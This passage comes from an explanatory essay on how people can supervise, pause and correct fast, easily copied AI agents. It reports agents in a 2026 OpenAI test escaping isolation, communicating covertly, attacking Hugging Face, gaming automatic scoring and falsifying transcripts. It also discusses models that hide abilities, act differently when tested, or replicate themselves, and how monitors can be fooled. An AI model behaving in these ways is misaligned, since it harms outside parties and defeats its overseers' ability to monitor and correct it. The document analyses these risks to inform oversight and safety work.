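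The fall in human review did not cause any obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss undiscovered defects, security problems, and code that will be hard to maintain, so the study does not show that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

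It also does not show that reviewers trusted AI-written code too much. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those written with AI were about as likely to receive a human review as the others, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to completion. Human review became less common across the whole company, but the study does not estimate how much of this decline AI caused. It also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and may not be typical.

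Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that had no sign of AI use, and the review rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it. For "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the review rate was below 30 per cent. It had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so automation can explain only part of the difference between fleet operators and other developers.

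### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets had to deal with machines that outpaced their supervisors well before AI agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss.

An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program sold about 35,000 of them, worth roughly $1.9 billion, in the 13 minutes before 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000.

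At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds to prevent prices from cascading further down. Some of the selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. In slides presented later that month, the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, also dated the start of the recovery to this pause.

Five seconds would hardly have been enough for staff to notice the danger, agree to stop trading and give the order. The computers could stop trading in that time because people had already decided when they should. Bainbridge recommended this approach. She wrote that systems that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build them if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

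The pause had a narrow effect. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program continued until 2:51, though prices were rising by then. The pause did not cover individual shares, where a second crisis had begun at about 2:45. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that the following month the SEC approved a rule that stops trading in a share on all US exchanges for five minutes if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes.

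Nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause. Research on other trading halts is broadly encouraging, but the benefits depend on the circumstances. Brugler and Linton found that halting trade in one security may not improve trading in that security, but helps stop problems from spreading to others when the market is falling and has the opposite effect when it is rising. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that operate such halts, studied four halts of the whole US market in March 2020. It found that share returns stabilised on average, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022).

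### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in a sealed environment and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports its scale. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, so they could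 get passing scores on tasks that were impossible to complete properly.

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unexpected activity by agents, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
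| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert reveals further activity by agents inside OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack |

OpenAI identified the source nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand why this communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

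Unlike in the flash crash, when people had only seconds to act, OpenAI staff had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. Even after 8 July, when the agents set up the main message board for the attack, more than two days passed before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff had enough time to prevent the attack, had they recognised the danger and stopped the tests.

In principle, the staff could also have read the messages. Seventy thousand messages and files over about five days is nine or ten a minute, so that many people reading at once could have kept up if each item took one minute. Many items would have taken longer because the messages were highly technical. But the staff would first have had to know that they should read them.

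Auditing the incident afterwards was hard too. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to review. They had to leave much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation into the causes could take weeks or months. Auditors also need records that agents cannot change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its own monitors read.

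### Automated monitors

An automated monitor can read as fast as the agents write. Suppose one examines all 6,000 actions per hour in the staffing example, catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. It would produce about 60 false alarms an hour, which two people could check at two minutes each. If they judged every alarm correctly, they would miss 10 per cent of bad actions, compared with 99 per cent if they checked a random sample instead.

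Human reviewers might miss real problems because they would be rare. If one action in 10,000 is bad, the monitor would catch about one every two hours, among more than 100 false alarms. Reviewers could easily get used to dismissing alarms. Reducing false alarms would therefore help them stay attentive as well as save them time.

AI monitors benefit from the same properties as the agents they watch. An operator can copy a good monitor and assign a copy to every agent instance. Language models also read text faster and more cheaply than they write it, so reading everything the agents write should cost much less than producing it.

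Since the attack, OpenAI has expanded its use of monitors that examine agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after it knew what to look for. The June alert also shows that detection is not enough if the people who receive the warning let the agents continue.

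### Limits and pauses

A company can use the staffing formula in reverse to decide how many agents to run. Twenty reviewers who spend two minutes on each action can check 600 actions an hour, enough for 100 instances that each take six actions an hour. To run more instances, the company must hire more reviewers, have each instance act less often or check a smaller share of the actions. Bainbridge similarly argued that if an operator has to follow a plant computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

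A speed limit on AI agents could apply only to consequential actions, such as spending money or changing a live database, so that the agents could still think and prepare at full speed. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the actions that are uncertain or could have a large impact, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This reduces approval fatigue, but a harmful action that the software misclassifies as routine would never reach a reviewer.

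Limiting the number of agents that can communicate may also limit what they can do. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Smaller, properly isolated groups would have had fewer discoveries to build on. But legitimate projects would lose the benefits of large teams, and any limit on the rate of actions adds to the delays caused by approval.

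Mandatory pauses let agents work at full speed until something looks wrong. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Under its new rules, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rules they would have needed evidence that continuing was safe.

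An hour's delay would have been short enough to stop the Hugging Face attack but far too long to stop the flash crash. In the staffing example, 1,000 instances would take 6,000 more actions during that hour. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if staff do not respond to an alert. Automatic shutdown suits tests because a company can usually stop them without much harm. Bainbridge recommended it where it is simple and cheap, but pointed out that an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead. Similarly, the operators of an AI system that controlled a power grid would need a safe way to keep the power on while the system was paused.

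### When monitors have the same faults

An automated monitor may miss the agents' mistakes, because language models' errors are often correlated. If an agent wrongly treats a customer's private data as public, a monitor with the same weights may make the same mistake.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of bad actions get past both. But if the second monitor misses half of the actions that the first one misses, 5 per cent get through. Adding more copies of either monitor would do little to reduce this.

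Agents may also try to deceive a monitor. In the July tests, they put much of their joint effort into fooling or tampering with the automatic scoring. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, but the agents may see an automated monitor as more like a scoring program than a person.

These problems are a reason to use different kinds of monitors. Prices triggered the 2010 trading pause, so it did not depend on trading programs judging the market correctly. Similarly, an alarm that sounds whenever a sealed test connects to the internet does not depend on whether a model classifies the connection as harmless. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal and warns that agents may attack the controls.

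Operators can also test monitors by planting bad actions among the system's real actions. This partly answers Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm stops working. A monitor that catches every one of 300 planted actions probably misses at most about 1 per cent of actions of that kind. The test doesn't measure how well the monitor catches kinds of bad action that nobody thought to plant.

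Independent controls and regular testing work best against harms that a simple rule can define, such as a forbidden connection or a payment above a fixed limit. They protect less well against harms that take expert judgement to recognise. If an agent writes a long safety report with a subtle reasoning error, a simple rule will not find it, other language models may make the same error, and there may not be enough experts to read every report.

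## Does easy copying make a digital mind harder or easier to stop and correct?

Supervision helps only if someone can act on the problems supervisors find. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in its AI model can stop every instance if it runs them all itself, but if anyone else has the weights, it can stop only its own.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of a model, and a thief has copied the weights to a server abroad. Even if the company shuts down its instances, the thief can still run as many as his hardware allows. To get rid of the model, investigators would have to find every copy of the weights, including backups that nobody is running. If they have a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 copies, and these chances are independent, they have only a 37 per cent chance of finding them all.

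Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, explains that people who download a model can cheaply remove its training to refuse harmful requests and switch off any monitoring. The developer does not host these copies, so it cannot repair them. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

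Keeping the best models on company servers may only delay the problem. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The delay is still useful if it gives defenders time to prepare. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

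### Tests of self-replication

A model might also copy itself, without anyone stealing its weights. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published *RepliBench*, a set of tests to measure the abilities this would take. A model would have to obtain its own weights and some computing power, start a copy on that hardware and keep it running.

AISI reports results over time for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They were worse at installing a copy on a new machine and keeping access to it.

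The tests behind these figures examine each ability separately, and some use simulated versions of payment companies and cloud providers. A real escape would require a model to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing, so 60 per cent is not the chance that an attempt would succeed. If there were four steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, only 13 per cent of attempts would succeed. The true figure could be lower, because models are weaker at the later steps, or higher, if they could keep trying.

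AISI therefore treats failure on the separate tasks as more informative than success. A model that cannot do them probably cannot replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to put them together. Black and colleagues found no credible threat of self-replication when they published the tests, and in December 2025 AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

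AISI's blog listed no newer replication scores by 26 October 2026, but other organisations had published some results. In a test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, several models tried to copy themselves to another computer on a closed network, and some succeeded. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* explains that the researchers told the models to do this and deliberately left security flaws for them to find. The test shows that some models can copy themselves across a weakly defended network when told to, but not that they would try without being told.

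In October 2026, Anthropic warned that models might soon be able to replicate without access to data centres, though models with fewer than 30 billion parameters still struggled to complete the whole process (Reuters, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, 2026). AISI similarly found that models could do many of the steps but had trouble with the later ones.

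### What would limit a runaway copy

An escaped model would need hardware. Sotala estimated how many copies of a digital mind could run on a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have taken over. He took the largest botnet in the research he cites, with 350,000 machines, and assumed that each future computer would be 100 times as powerful as those in a volunteer computing project of the time. Those averaged about 3.4 billion operations per second. If the mind needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, the number of copies would be

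350,000 × 3.4 billion × 100 / 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 12,000

The answer depends almost entirely on the last assumption. If a brain emulation needed 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, the same botnet could run only one copy, at about an eighth of normal speed. That estimate leaves out the delays in sending signals between home computers, which would slow the copy much further.

Memory is a tighter limit for today's large language models. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 gigabytes and would need at least seven H100 chips. Those chips would use almost 5 kilowatts, as much as two or three electric heaters running constantly, so their owner would probably notice. A 30-billion-parameter model would take up only 15 gigabytes and could run on a good gaming computer. Smaller models could therefore spread most easily. They are usually less capable, although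 they are improving too.

A copy would also have to pay for any hardware it rented. If Hanson's argument about wages is right, competition between copies would eventually push their earnings down to the cost of the hardware, and their number would then stop growing. Sotala suggests that a mind might set up a front company and act through it. The mind would still have to get past identity checks at banks and other financial services.

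Large files are also easy to notice. Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian, in comments quoted by Futurism, that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every break-in would be very noticeable. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, is more worried. He thinks the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI system, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

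O'Reilly points out that malicious software has copied itself for decades, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also says the threat is less new than it seems. This is only partly reassuring because, although security companies have a lot of experience with such programs, some worms have kept infecting machines for years after they became easy to detect. An AI system might also be able to change its approach when a defence blocked it, which an ordinary worm cannot do.

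### Which copies become common

Even if no model ever escapes, people could gradually lose control over what most copies are like. Hendrycks argues that natural selection can act on AI systems because it needs only three conditions, identified by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions can hold without genes or any intention to spread.

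Suppose most companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, but a few tell theirs only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second group has more options and might make more money, so other companies copy its approach. If there is one agent of the second kind for every 1,000 of the first, and that ratio rises by 10 per cent each generation, the two kinds will be equally common after 73 generations. That would take 17 months if companies replaced their agents every week. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take about 1,800 years.

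Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that unregulated selection would let whatever reproduces best in the very short run override the values of governments and voters.

Exact copying can also work against selection, because it removes variation. If a checksum confirms that every instance runs from the same file, no instance has different weights to pass on. Differences would come mainly from people who retrain the model or change its instructions. Selection can also favour good behaviour. Farmers breed tame animals, and customers may prefer AI systems that obey the law. But customers can select only for what they see, and Hendrycks notes that a system can spread because it appears useful, whether or not it is.

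### Pausing, restoring and correcting

Copying makes correction much easier for a company that still controls its model. The company can stop an instance, save the weights and context state, and later resume from exactly the same point. The instance loses only time, though it may miss deadlines, whereas a person suspended from work during an investigation may lose income and reputation. Because a mistaken pause does so little harm, the company can pause an instance without being sure that something is wrong.

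Snapshots, or saved states, also let an operator undo changes to a mind. If a malicious web page corrupts an agent's instructions at three o'clock, the operator can restore the two o'clock snapshot and lose an hour of work. Restoring it does not reverse any emails or payments the agent has sent since two o'clock. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved version of a mind could also review later changes to it and veto them. This could help if a change made the mind more obedient, since the altered mind might no longer object.

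Copies also let a supervisor test a mind in ways that would be impossible with a person. Shulman's method is to train many copies differently and keep the best, and a supervisor could use it to choose safer versions. Some changes might cause problems only later, so Sotala suggests testing each copy intensively over a long period.

A supervisor could also use copies to learn why a mind behaves badly. Suppose the supervisor asks 10,000 copies of the same snapshot to reveal a secret, and tells half of them that someone is monitoring the conversation. If 10 of the copies that were told reveal the secret and 100 of the others do, the warning almost certainly caused the difference. Nobody could run this experiment on one person, who would remember the first request when the second arrived.

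Once developers find a correction, they can send the new weights to every machine they control. A hospital that changes a procedure, by contrast, has to retrain each nurse, and some may forget. But a bad update to a digital mind also reaches every instance. Developers can reduce this risk by updating 1 per cent of instances first and comparing them with the rest.

OpenAI stopped many instances with a single decision in September 2026. It said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as running them with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause came after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier attempts by agents to probe US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

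Pausing as many people would have required thousands of separate instructions, and some people might have ignored them. But OpenAI could also have stopped its agents before the Hugging Face attack in July, and did not act in time. This kind of pause also works only on computers the company controls.

### The same powers in other hands

Anyone who has the weights and the hardware has all these powers. A thief can also take snapshots, try 10,000 ways of persuading a stolen model to help with a crime, and keep the one that works. Bostrom and Shulman point out that attackers can experiment on one exact copy of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use them against every other copy. A digital mind with its own hardware could also keep backups of itself, so deleting it would be no easier than deleting stolen weights.

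Testing more copies will not expose a mind that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no written reasoning about doing so, but in a few cases models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The search relied on a monitor that read the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed underperformance that the models never wrote about. Models can also hide abilities when researchers tell them to, sometimes well enough to fool automatic monitors.

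Snapshots can make a test harder for an agent to detect. An operator can copy an agent halfway through a real job and let the copy continue in a simulation. The copy remembers the real job, so the start of the test need not look different from ordinary work. The simulation would still have to be convincing enough that the copy did not notice the change.

If digital minds can have experiences, some of these methods could also harm them. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other experts, who disagreed about whether protecting people from AI systems would support or conflict with protecting the systems' welfare. Some noted that monitoring and shutdown might harm a conscious system. Testing thousands of conscious copies in frightening situations and then deleting them would be much harder to justify than pausing one.

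Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that society could later compensate them for restrictions it imposed for public safety. Storage is cheap, and saving the states would not weaken the restrictions. But operators would have to pause systems instead of deleting them, and future owners would have to keep the promise of compensation.

### A million obedient copies

A model that always obeys its owner is safe only if its owner can be trusted. People who try to seize a country by force usually need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one mind do the same work and all make the same choice, with a 1 per cent chance that they refuse, the plot has a 99 per cent chance of getting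 past them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group might exploit this. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then use. Or a few people could have sole access to the AI systems that are best at planning, weapons design or cyberattacks.

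Copying can also protect against a coup. If developers train a model to refuse illegal orders, and the training works, every copy will refuse. An army of these copies might be more reliable than human soldiers, who can give in to threats or bribes. The risk then moves to the training, because a person who secretly changed the weights could change how the whole army behaves.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that several groups in society jointly supervise and control any autonomous military or security force. For example, changing the AI's weights or using lethal force could require approval from three of five institutions. Routine work could continue at full speed, but an emergency might not leave time for a vote. The institutions would also need their own experts, or they might approve changes they did not understand.

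A small group with a million copies would still need electricity, chips and factories, and until robots could run these, the workers there could refuse to co-operate. The group might also face rival companies or governments with their own models. Its copies would share any security flaw, so one attack could disable or capture them all. Bostrom and Shulman note that taking over digital workers leaves the hardware intact, so the attacker gains everything that hardware can produce. The ability to capture copies this way makes a coup that relies on them easier to reverse, but it also makes stealing control of someone else's copies more tempting.

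### Votes, payments and reproduction

Easy copying would also cause problems in a society that gave digital minds legal rights. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some ordinary democratic principles would stop working if minds could reproduce at will.

If every digital mind had a vote in a country with 10 million voters, someone could make 10 million copies of a loyal supporter shortly before an election. At $12,000 a year per copy, running them all for one day would cost about $330 million, if enough chips were available. A minimum voting age would help, but a copy with 40 years of memories could argue that those years count toward its age.

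Payments to citizens raise a similar problem. Suppose the government gives everyone $12,000 a year. A digital mind could make a copy, which would receive $12,000 and use it to pay for its own hardware. That copy could then make another. Each payment would support one more mind until the government ran out of money or the world ran out of chips. Paying everyone less would not solve this, because an amount too small to cover a person's food and housing might still cover a digital mind's costs.

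Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if they could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine. They expect that governments would limit reproduction, and suggest that similar rules could be fair for digital minds. Parents might have to put down a bond large enough to meet each new mind's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. A person who made exact copies of herself might have to share her one vote with them, so copying would bring no political advantage.

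Sharing votes works less well in other cases. A copy that has lived separately for 20 years may have different opinions and a good claim to a full vote. A company that makes digital minds has no vote to share, and it could design minds that differ in most respects but always support the same party. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue in their later paper that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

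Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, even if these have the same moral status as other minds. This would remove a reason to make them, but it would punish the copies for something their creator did. Ordinary punishment might not deter a group whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest that penalties could instead target the group's goals or the people who created it.

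Another approach is to design most new minds to support the rights of existing people. Shulman and Bostrom think this could help keep a compromise stable after digital minds outnumber humans, but they ask whether it is acceptable to shape a mind's wishes so precisely that it agrees to the arrangement. Parents teach their children values, yet many people would object to engineering a child's genes to make the child obedient.

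There might not be much time to settle these questions. In Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, the median estimate was that, within five years of the first conscious digital mind, such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people. The sample probably overrepresented people who already thought the subject important, so the number is only a rough guide.

Limits on copying would be hard to enforce, because someone could break them on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware powerful enough to run digital minds. They suggest a digital inspector that examines a computer, reports only whether it has found a crime, and then discards its memories of everything else. Publishing the inspector's code would let people check how it worked. They would also need to know that the copy on their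 computer was running that code, and that no one had saved its memories before it discarded them.
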